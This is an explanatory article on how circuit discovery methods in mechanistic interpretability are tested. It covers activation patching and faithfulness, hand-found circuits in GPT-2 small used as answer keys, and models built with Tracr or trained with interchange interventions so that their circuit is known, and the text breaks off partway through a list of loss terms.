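# Testing circuit discovery methods on toy tasks and on models with known circuits

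## What circuit discovery is and what a test of it needs

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of parts in a trained neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a network has learned. Most of the work studies simple behaviours in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In a standard example, indirect object identification (IOI), a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Tracing by hand is slow, so researchers have since written algorithms that automate the search. It is hard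 to check whether these algorithms find the right parts, because nobody has a list of the right parts for an ordinary trained model.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model first turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as components communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream, which runs from input to output at every token position. The components are attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, each made of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them), which transform the information at a single position. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. After the last layer, a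 matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the logits into probabilities.

Since components only ever add to the stream, the logits are a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the full version, which comes to

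logits = (input embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × W

where W is the final matrix. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each reading.) What a component in the middle of the network reads is a sum of the same kind: the input embedding plus whatever earlier components have added. An experimenter can therefore change one term of one such sum and leave the rest alone, and this is what makes it natural to draw the model as a graph.

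A node in the graph is a component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. An edge is the path by which one node's output reaches another. Edges skip layers freely, so a head in the first layer has an edge to every component in all the layers above. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 nodes plus the input and the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the number of edges at 32,491. (It is this large because each head takes three separate inputs, two that settle which positions it draws on and one that settles what it copies from them, and each input has edges of its own.)

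A circuit is a subset of a model's nodes and edges that someone proposes is responsible for one behaviour. In principle any subset of edges is a candidate, so GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 candidates, too many for any method to try them all.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Wang and colleagues counted the same head at two token positions as two nodes and left the MLP layers out of their search. Others treat single neurons as nodes. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe newer work that replaces the MLP layers with more interpretable substitutes and traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Benchmarks mostly compare coarser methods, which use heads and MLP layers as nodes and find one circuit for a whole set of prompts.

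### One patching experiment

Most discovery methods build on activation patching. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given prompt. In patching, the experimenter replaces that activation with the same component's activation on another prompt and looks at how the model's output changes.

Take the IOI sentence as the original prompt. The experiment also needs a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for a change that alters the correct answer or removes the information needed for it. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Mary and John are now about equally plausible. The output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With invented figures, the experiment goes like this:

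1. Run the model on the original prompt. "Mary" gets a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.4, a difference of 3.6.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every component's activation. "Mary" gets 13.3 and "John" 13.1, a difference of 0.2.
3. Run the original prompt again, but at one chosen head substitute the stored activation from step 2, and let everything after it recompute. The logit difference comes out at 2.1.

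The substitution lowered the result by 1.5, so the head was carrying something that differs between the two prompts, presumably related to John's name occurring twice, and later components were using it. The experimenter then repeats step 3 for each of the other heads. Most substitutions would barely change the result, say to 3.5. A few might raise it, say to 4.4, which means that the head normally works against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found heads like that in GPT-2 small. The experimenter can also test a single edge by substituting the stored activation only in the sum that one later component reads.

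The real numbers are close to the invented ones. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to words that are neither name. The logit difference compares only the two names, so those other words don't affect it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference because it can also detect components with a negative effect.

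An experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, running the counterfactual prompt and restoring one activation from the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can identify different components. Suppose a later component needs signals from both head A and head B. Replacing either head's activation in the original run breaks the behaviour, so this direction identifies both heads. Restoring only one head in the counterfactual run has no effect, because the other is still wrong. If either head's signal is enough, restoring one head at a time identifies both, while replacing one at a time identifies neither. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when they disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied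 the name instead.

A patching result also concerns only the difference between two prompts. Both sentences in the example are in English, mention a store and call for a name, so a component that handles any of those things will appear to have no effect. Other counterfactuals reveal other components. If Mary instead of John gives the drink, the right answer becomes "John", which changes both the right name and its place in the sentence. If the two names are swapped throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the answer is again "John", but it still comes first, so a component that tracks only position will appear to have no effect. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task, and they fix one for every prompt so that all methods are tested on the same comparison.

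### Ablation and faithfulness

Patching in a counterfactual activation is one way of ablating a component, that is, of removing the information it carries. Zero ablation is a simpler way, which sets the activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant, so zeroing can cause damage unrelated to the task. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. In IOI sentences a name always occurs twice, and averaging over them would have preserved the signal that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation on another prompt, which may be a random one or, in the counterfactual variant,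 the matched one from the example above.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant vector. Gradient descent tunes the vector to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Li and Janson reason that a replacement value deletes information and may also feed later components false information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component matters, and the optimal constant keeps spoofing small, though it doesn't always eliminate it. On IOI, for the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacement with zero.

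Ablation also makes it possible to run a circuit on its own. The experimenter feeds in the original prompt, leaves the edges inside the circuit alone and makes every other edge carry an ablated value. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the input to a node is

Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

with one term for each edge that leads into the node. Here z is the sending node's output in the current run, z′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the original prompt, and with none it is the model on the counterfactual.

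Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run this way, preserves the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference, in practice an average over many prompts, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. To go on with the invented figures, the full model scores 3.6 and the empty circuit 0.2. Suppose a circuit of a few hundred edges scores 3.1. Then f = (3.1 − 0.2) / (3.6 − 0.2) = 2.9 / 3.4, or about 0.85. A value of 0 would mean that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the empty one, and a value of 1 that its logit difference equals the full model's.

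The faithfulness score, f, can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that push the output away from the correct answer might score 4.1, which would give an f of 1.15. Barez and colleagues point out that f can also fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the full model and the empty circuit score nearly the same. Some published figures use a different formula. Wang and colleagues get 87% for their IOI circuit by dividing its shortfall of 0.46 by the model's score of 3.56 and subtracting the result from 1, without using an empty circuit. Faithfulness also means little without the size of the circuit, because the complete model always has a faithfulness of 1.

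### Testing without the true circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ask whether a discovery method identifies the subgraph that carries out the behaviour and whether it leaves out components that play no part. Answering either question requires knowing the subgraph, and nobody knows it for an ordinary trained model, because gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve predictions without showing what each head does. Researchers therefore use one of three substitutes: a reference circuit, a known circuit, or faithfulness alone.

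A reference circuit is one that researchers have found by hand in a trained model. Conmy and colleagues used several to test their discovery algorithm. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. How much this agreement shows depends on how good the reference circuit is. Wang and colleagues tested their own IOI circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the resulting scores. The scores stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09, against a total score of 3.56. The circuit evidently misses something that the model can use, and a discovery method that found the missing part would be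 penalized for it. High overlap with a reference circuit can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues compared two methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with the reference circuits, and found that one method's circuits were more faithful.

Testing a method on a model with a known circuit removes doubt about which edges are right. Researchers choose the circuit first and then make a model to fit it, either by compiling a written program into transformer weights or by training a model under constraints. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for IOI because without one they could not compute precision (the share of the returned edges that are right) or recall (the share of the right edges that the method returned). However, a method that does well on a designed model may do badly on one trained without a planned circuit. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads and heads that work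 against the correct answer, and a designed circuit may lack both.

Faithfulness can be measured without knowing the correct circuit, so it can be tested on any model that can perform the task. Mueller and colleagues measure it in four ordinary models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. High faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour under one kind of ablation, but not that the model relies on that circuit alone. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. Either circuit would be perfectly faithful but only half the explanation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this in real models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Repeated runs of one discovery method on a copying task returned circuits with different edges that did the same computation, so there may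 be no single correct circuit for a method to recover.

A careful test uses more than one of the substitutes, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a task that the model performs well, with counterfactual prompts and a measure such as the logit difference.
2. Choose a model, either an ordinary one (with a reference circuit, if there is one) or one that contains a known circuit.
3. Run the competing methods on the same prompts, and include a random selection of edges as a floor.
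4. Score the circuits against the answer key where one exists, and by faithfulness at several circuit sizes where none does.
5. Check whether a high score survives other ablations and other prompts, and whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses.
6. Repeat the exercise on larger models and on behaviours less tidy than choosing between two names.

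## Choosing a language task: indirect objects, greater-than and docstrings

To test a circuit discovery method, researchers need a behaviour for it to explain, and they often reuse a few behaviours for which somebody has already worked out a circuit by hand. The three most common are indirect object identification, greater-than, and completing the documentation of a Python function, which are alike mainly in being convenient to use.

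In all three tasks, the answer (or its deciding part) is a single token, so the experimenter can measure the model's performance from the logits at one position. To arrange this for IOI, Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. Prompts from the same template therefore line up position by position. This makes matched counterfactuals easy to write, since changing a name or a year leaves everything else in place. Small models with public weights, such as GPT-2 small, can also do these tasks.

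Finally, these tasks are convenient because a person can guess an algorithm for them before examining the model. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing IOI. Their guessed algorithm lists the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. A researcher with such a guess knows what to look for, in this case heads that detect a repeated name. However, tasks with algorithms that are this easy to guess probably have tidier solutions than most of what a language model does.

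### The IOI circuit, group by group

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that they introduced. Path patching replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen receiver. All other heads keep their original outputs until the signal reaches the receiver. The researchers first used the final logits as the receiver, then the heads they found to affect the logits, then the heads that fed those, and so on.

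The description below follows the circuit in the order the model computes it, again using the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A head "attends to" a position when it draws information from there, and a label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

**Duplicate-token heads** (0.1, 3.0 and the weaker 0.10) act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John", and their output indicates that the name has occurred before and where.

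**Induction heads** (5.5, 6.9 and two weaker ones) produce the same signal with the help of two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which copy information about each token to the position after it. The position of "went" therefore holds information about the "John" before it. At the second "John", the induction heads match that information and attend to "went". Induction heads are common in language models and usually continue repeated patterns. After A B and a later A, they make B more likely. Here that would mean predicting "went", which doesn't help with the task. The circuit instead uses their output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded.

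**S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for the subject, John) act at the final "to". They attend mostly to the second "John" and carry its signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John". The signal could consist of the name itself or of its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name was different, the position was different, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

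2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is original, unrelated or reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal score. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

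**Name mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the final "to". They attend to earlier names and copy them. They mostly copy "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John". To check the copying, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

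**Negative name mover heads** (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names as name mover heads do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss during training when a prediction is wrong.

**Backup name mover heads** are the eight heads that take over when the three name movers are disabled. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly follow the subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. The negative heads also help compensate, because they suppress the right answer less once the name movers are gone.

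With the previous-token heads, these groups add up to 26 heads. Wang and colleagues put the circuit through three tests. The first is faithfulness, on which it scored 87%. The second, completeness, requires the circuit C and the full model M to keep similar average logit differences F when an experimenter removes the same set of heads K from both, so that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. Whole groups of heads gave small gaps, as random sets did. The large gaps came from a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time, and the sets it found usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The third test, minimality, requires that each head matters in at least some setting: there must be a set K such that removing the head on top of K changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, but the smallest changes were only about 1% of the full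 model's score.

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one, and the comparison shows why three tests are needed. The smaller circuit has 13 heads and omits the backup heads, the negative heads and the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so someone who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it. But it was less complete, and it diverged from the model as soon as random sets or whole groups of heads were removed.

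The circuit also doesn't cover MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues left them running throughout. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these later layers together destroyed the behaviour, so they contribute something that the circuit doesn't include.

### Greater-than

MLP layers do most of the work in the second task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is acceptable. GPT-2 treats common years, such as 1700, as single tokens and splits most others into two halves, so they used only years that split. Since there are many right answers, they measured the probability difference

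Σ p(y) for y > 32 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32

where p(y) is the model's probability for the ending y. The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817. For the counterfactual they changed the start year's last two digits to 01, which makes nearly every ending acceptable.

The circuit has seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, and the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11. The heads attend to the "32" and copy it to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the later years, MLP layer 11 raises only those of roughly the next 50 years, and MLP layer 8 acts mainly through the other three. In MLP layer 10, the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons approximate greater-than, which no single neuron computes.

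The circuit kept a probability difference of 0.727, or 89.5% of the original, when the rest of the model received the counterfactual prompt. When the circuit received the counterfactual prompt and the rest of the model received the real one, the difference fell to −0.366. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without it.

"Greater-than" may not be the right name for what the circuit does. When Hanna and colleagues tested it on other prompts, the circuit alone recovered 98.8% of performance for events that "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9% for price ranges. For a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, until they added one more MLP layer and two more heads. They also found prompts where GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and gets the answer wrong. If an event "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer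 must be at most 32, but the model predicts a larger number. The same happens with years BC, which count down. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where greater-than would be useful, the model repeats 32 and relies on different components. The experiments could not rule out that the circuit is partly a lookup table of which years follow which.

### Docstrings

The third circuit comes from a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, looked through Python code for text that this model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did. The clearest case was the docstring, a description at the top of a function that often lists the function's arguments in order. A prompt looks roughly like this (the names are invented):

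```
def f(self, road, pen, load, size, files, last):
    """short description
    :param load: first note
    :param size: second note
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", because "files" follows "size" in the first line. Without the extra arguments "road" and "pen", a model could also get the answer by counting lines or by picking the first argument not yet mentioned. Heimersheim and Janiak believe the model uses more than one of these algorithms, so they added the extra arguments to make sure only one algorithm would still give the right answer. This lowered the model's accuracy from about 75% to 56%, where chance is 17%.

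The circuit works by matching the two occurrences of "size". In the first line, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about "size" forward, first to the comma and then to "files". Head 1.4 has a second role at the end of the prompt, where it acts as an induction head and fetches "size" from the line above. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then attend to the position with matching information and copy "files".

The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the other two. With only its eight heads intact, the model was right 42% of the time. Adding a ninth head, 1.0, raised this to 48%, and adding two more raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads evidently work against the correct answer. Heimersheim and Janiak tested the list of heads but not the connections between them, because they had no software to do so.

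### From case studies to a test set

Conmy and colleagues used these studies, which set out to explain particular behaviours, to test algorithms. They collected six tasks: the three above, two small programs compiled into transformers, and induction, in which a model completes a repeated name (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"). For every task but induction, they had a known circuit to compare results with. Each edge of the model is either in that circuit or not, so finding a circuit becomes a classification problem that a program can score.

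An answer key of this kind has to list edges, but the original studies mostly described heads and groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to fill in the missing edges. For IOI, when one group of heads feeds another, they connected every head in the first group to every head in the second. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had not investigated. For greater-than, the original circuit included all the earlier components that influence where the middle heads attend. Those edges would have made up more than half of the key, so as a compromise they kept only the ones from early MLP layers. For docstrings, they dropped two of the eight heads because those heads' outputs don't change between the original and counterfactual prompts. Their graph also doesn't have separate nodes for different token positions, so a single node represents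 both jobs of head 1.4.

They then ran each answer key as a circuit, with everything outside it ablated:

| Task | Edges in the key | Measure | Full model | Key alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 |
| Greater-than | 262 | probability difference | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Docstring | 37 | logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 |

The full-model scores differ a little from those in the original studies because the prompts differ. The IOI prompts, for example, all came from one of the original 15 templates. The first two keys reproduce most of the behaviour. The docstring key does not. Its score is negative, which means that on average some wrong argument name gets a higher logit than the right one. Conmy and colleagues warn that the "ground truth" circuits are not fully reliable, because they probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

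Developers of later software have had to make similar choices. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for a circuit discovery library, describes a function that returns the "official" edges of the docstring circuit. Where the original post did not specify a token position, the library's author included every position in a long stretch of the prompt.

### Who still uses these tasks

Three recent papers on discovery methods and tools all rely on IOI. They are a hand-picked sample, so they can't show what share of the field relies on the old tasks.

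In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduce a method that adds adjustable noise to every component and learns which ones can tolerate it. They tested it only on IOI and greater-than, which they say they chose for a fair comparison with earlier work. They also ran it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to see whether it scales, again using IOI.

In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) used GPT-2 and two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Their tasks were IOI, with a single template, and predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Researchers had already found circuits for both tasks by hand. Zheng, He and colleagues call the 2022 IOI circuit a ground truth and argue that recovering more of it makes their method's other circuits more credible. The circuit's gaps limit this argument. For instance, their method can return individual MLP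 neurons, but the 2022 circuit has none to compare them with.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 13 discovery algorithms. Six have been tested on four model families, while the other seven have so far been validated only on IOI in GPT-2. Seth and colleagues attribute the narrow choice of tasks to the fact that many methods need a matched counterfactual for every prompt. These counterfactuals are hard to construct from ordinary data, but they already exist for IOI.

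Two methods are hard to compare if each is tested on a different task, so it makes sense to reuse tasks. But any fault in a reused task or its answer key carries over into every later comparison.

### A few templates are not a grammatical skill

The name "indirect object identification" suggests a general ability, but the circuit only explains how GPT-2 small completes 15 sentence templates, all of which introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. The three-step algorithm fails on some other sentences with indirect objects. Suppose Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie would like some roller skates, and Bob then gives roller skates to someone. The algorithm outputs "Alice", the only name that appears once, but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The model must have some way of finding the indirect object that the circuit does not capture.

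Wang and colleagues found the same limit when they used the circuit to design difficult prompts. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of an IOI prompt, so that both names occurred twice. As expected from the circuit, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. This is evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition. But it still preferred the right name about three quarters of the time, even though the algorithm would have dropped both names and had nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts.

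A very small model can also solve the IOI templates. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on IOI alone, and one with a single layer, two heads and no MLP layers reached perfect accuracy. GPT-2 small uses 26 heads for the same task. Much of its circuit probably exists because the model learned from ordinary text, where simpler shortcuts would fail. Template prompts can show that these heads take part, but not what most of them are for.

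### Real components that count as errors

When a known circuit is used as an answer key, any unlisted component that a method returns counts as an error, even if the list is partly arbitrary. For the backup name movers, Wang and colleagues kept the heads whose effect exceeded 2% after they had disabled the regular name movers. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The selection does affect a method's score, because returning a head just below the cutoff counts as a false discovery and leaving out a listed backup head counts as a miss, even though these heads contribute little while the regular name movers are working.

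Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, removes edges that barely affect the output. When they ran it on IOI with a setting that keeps more edges than usual, it returned the negative name movers, which are in the key, but also heads such as 9.2 and 11.11, which are not. The extra heads may be mistakes by the algorithm or omissions from the key, but the score counts them as mistakes either way.

On the docstring task, ACDC returned head 1.0, which is missing from the original eight-head circuit, so its edges count as errors under an answer key based on those eight heads. But when Heimersheim and Janiak added this head by hand, the circuit's accuracy rose from 42% to 48%. They suspected that it matters only once most of the other heads have been disabled. If so, it may be compensating for the damage and play little part in the intact model. ACDC also disables more and more of the model as it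 runs, so its keeping head 1.0 doesn't show whether the head matters in the intact model.

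## Building a model whose circuit is known

Researchers can avoid doubts like those about head 1.0 in the docstring circuit by building a model to contain a chosen circuit. They can compile a program into weights or train a transformer under constraints that push it to follow the program. They can also train language models so sparse that people can read many of their parts directly, although nobody chooses those circuits in advance.

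### RASP, a programming language for transformers

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. For the input "hey", these are [h, e, y] and [0, 1, 2]. Each step is a computation that part of a transformer could perform.

Elementwise operations work on each position separately. Adding 1 to the positions gives [1, 2, 3], and testing whether each token is "e" gives [false, true, false]. In a transformer, MLP layers perform these operations.

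A program moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate. Select applies a rule to every pair of positions and records which pairs match. Aggregate then averages a sequence's values over each position's matches. To reverse a word, for example, a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end, then aggregates the tokens. Each position has only one match, so the average is the token at that match, and "hey" becomes "yeh". Together the two operations correspond to an attention head, with select determining where the head attends and aggregate determining what information it moves.

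Weiss and colleagues left out anything a transformer can't do, such as a loop that runs longer on some inputs than others. A program therefore gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads its task requires. The main restriction is that a person has to be able to write the program, which rules out tasks like general language modelling.

### Compiling a program into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present a compiler of that name, which turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example is frac_prevs, a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

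```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, the first line gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones. The third line averages the first result over the selected positions:

| Position | Tokens selected | Values of is_x | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
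| 2 | x a | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | x a c | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x a c x | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2/4 |

Tracr first represents the program as a graph, with a node for each operation, and computes which values each operation could produce. This is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then converts the operations one by one, using hand-built MLP layers for the elementwise operations and hand-built attention heads for each pair of select and aggregate. It arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices without any training.

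The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input, which includes the token, its position and a constant. The other two are reserved for is_x and frac_prevs. The model has four layers:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. Tracr's models always start with an attention layer, and this program has no use for one yet.
2. The first MLP layer reads the token at each position and writes is_x, which is 1, 0, 0, 1.
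3. The second attention layer has a head that attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones. It averages is_x over them and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4.
4. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the model reads its output from the frac_prevs dimension.

The head in the third step has to imitate a yes-or-no selection using attention weights, which vary continuously. An attention head gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplies all the scores by 100. After softmax, the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally, so the head at the last position gives each of the four tokens a weight of almost exactly 1/4. In some programs a position selects nothing, but the weights still have to sum to 1. Tracr therefore puts a special token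 at the start of every input, and a head attends to that token when nothing else is selected.

With heads and MLP layers as nodes, the circuit has four edges: from the input to the first MLP layer, from the input to the head, from that MLP layer to the head, and from the head to the output. Any other edge a discovery method returns is a mistake. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to guess the missing edges, which is unnecessary here.

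### Compiled models are too clean

Compiled models look very different inside from trained ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and that its features never overlap. Trained networks are thought to use superposition, storing many features in shared dimensions so that they can represent more features than they have dimensions. Compiled models also contain little apart from the circuit. They usually have only one or two attention heads per layer, so a method has few wrong heads to return. A trained language model has many components that serve other tasks, and a method has to reject nearly all of them.

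Compiled weights are so regular that a trained model can often translate them back into working code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs and trained a transformer to recover the code from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the translations computed the same function as the original and 26% matched it exactly. Thurnherr and Riesen list the difference between compiled and trained weights as an obstacle to any practical use, since trained weights are dense and lack this visible structure. A circuit discovery method could benefit from the same regularities even if its designers didn't intend it to. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating a test on compiled models as a "minimum bar" and not as full validation.

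"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also compresses compiled models to try to make them more realistic. The compiled weights stay fixed, and a single trained matrix maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalises differences from the original model in the final output and in each layer's output. The frac_prevs model went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task mostly kept their own dimensions. The tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared because the program never needs to tell them apart. The position variables overlapped, giving a small, controlled case of superposition.

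However, the compressed models did not always implement the original program. One program sorts a list of numbers by working out the target position of each. Its compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed model did the task. Compression also leaves the model's structure unchanged, so components that were entirely zero before are still there afterwards, as Gupta and colleagues note.

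### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

A semi-synthetic model is trained by gradient descent, like an ordinary model, but under constraints that make it implement a chosen circuit. The basic technique is interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher starts with a model that is already understood, such as a compiled transformer, and assigns each of its working parts to a component of a new transformer. During training, the researcher applies the same activation patch to both models and penalises the new one if its output differs.

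For example, suppose the original input is x a c x and the second input is a x x x. On the second input, is_x is [0, 1, 1, 1]. Substituting that value for the original is_x in the compiled frac_prevs model changes the output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The new transformer has an MLP layer assigned to is_x. When that layer's activation is replaced with the one from the second input, the new transformer should give the same four fractions. If it doesn't, either the layer doesn't carry is_x or later components get the information from somewhere else. In both cases, gradient descent adjusts the weights.

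The weakness of this technique is that it only ever patches components that belong to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which is meant to be in the circuit. To see how this can go wrong, suppose that node A outputs 3x + 2, node B outputs x, node C outputs −x, and the network adds them together (these particular nodes are invented):

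- With x = 1 and no patching, the network gives 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct.
- If A's output is replaced with its value for x = 4, the network gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14. This is also correct, because 3 × 4 + 2 = 14.
- If B's output is replaced with its value for x = 4, the network gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The answer should have stayed at 5, because B is not supposed to matter.

Interchange intervention training never applies the third patch, so it would accept this network. The ground-truth circuit would then list only A, and a discovery method that correctly detected the influence of B and C would score lower for it.

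Gupta and colleagues' stricter version, strict interchange intervention training, adds the missing test. It has three loss terms:

1. The interchange loss patches a component in the circuit and compares the output with that of the understood model after the same patch.
2. The strictness loss patches a component outside the circuit and compares the output with the correct answer for the original input.
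3. The behaviour loss patches nothing and compares the output with the correct answer.

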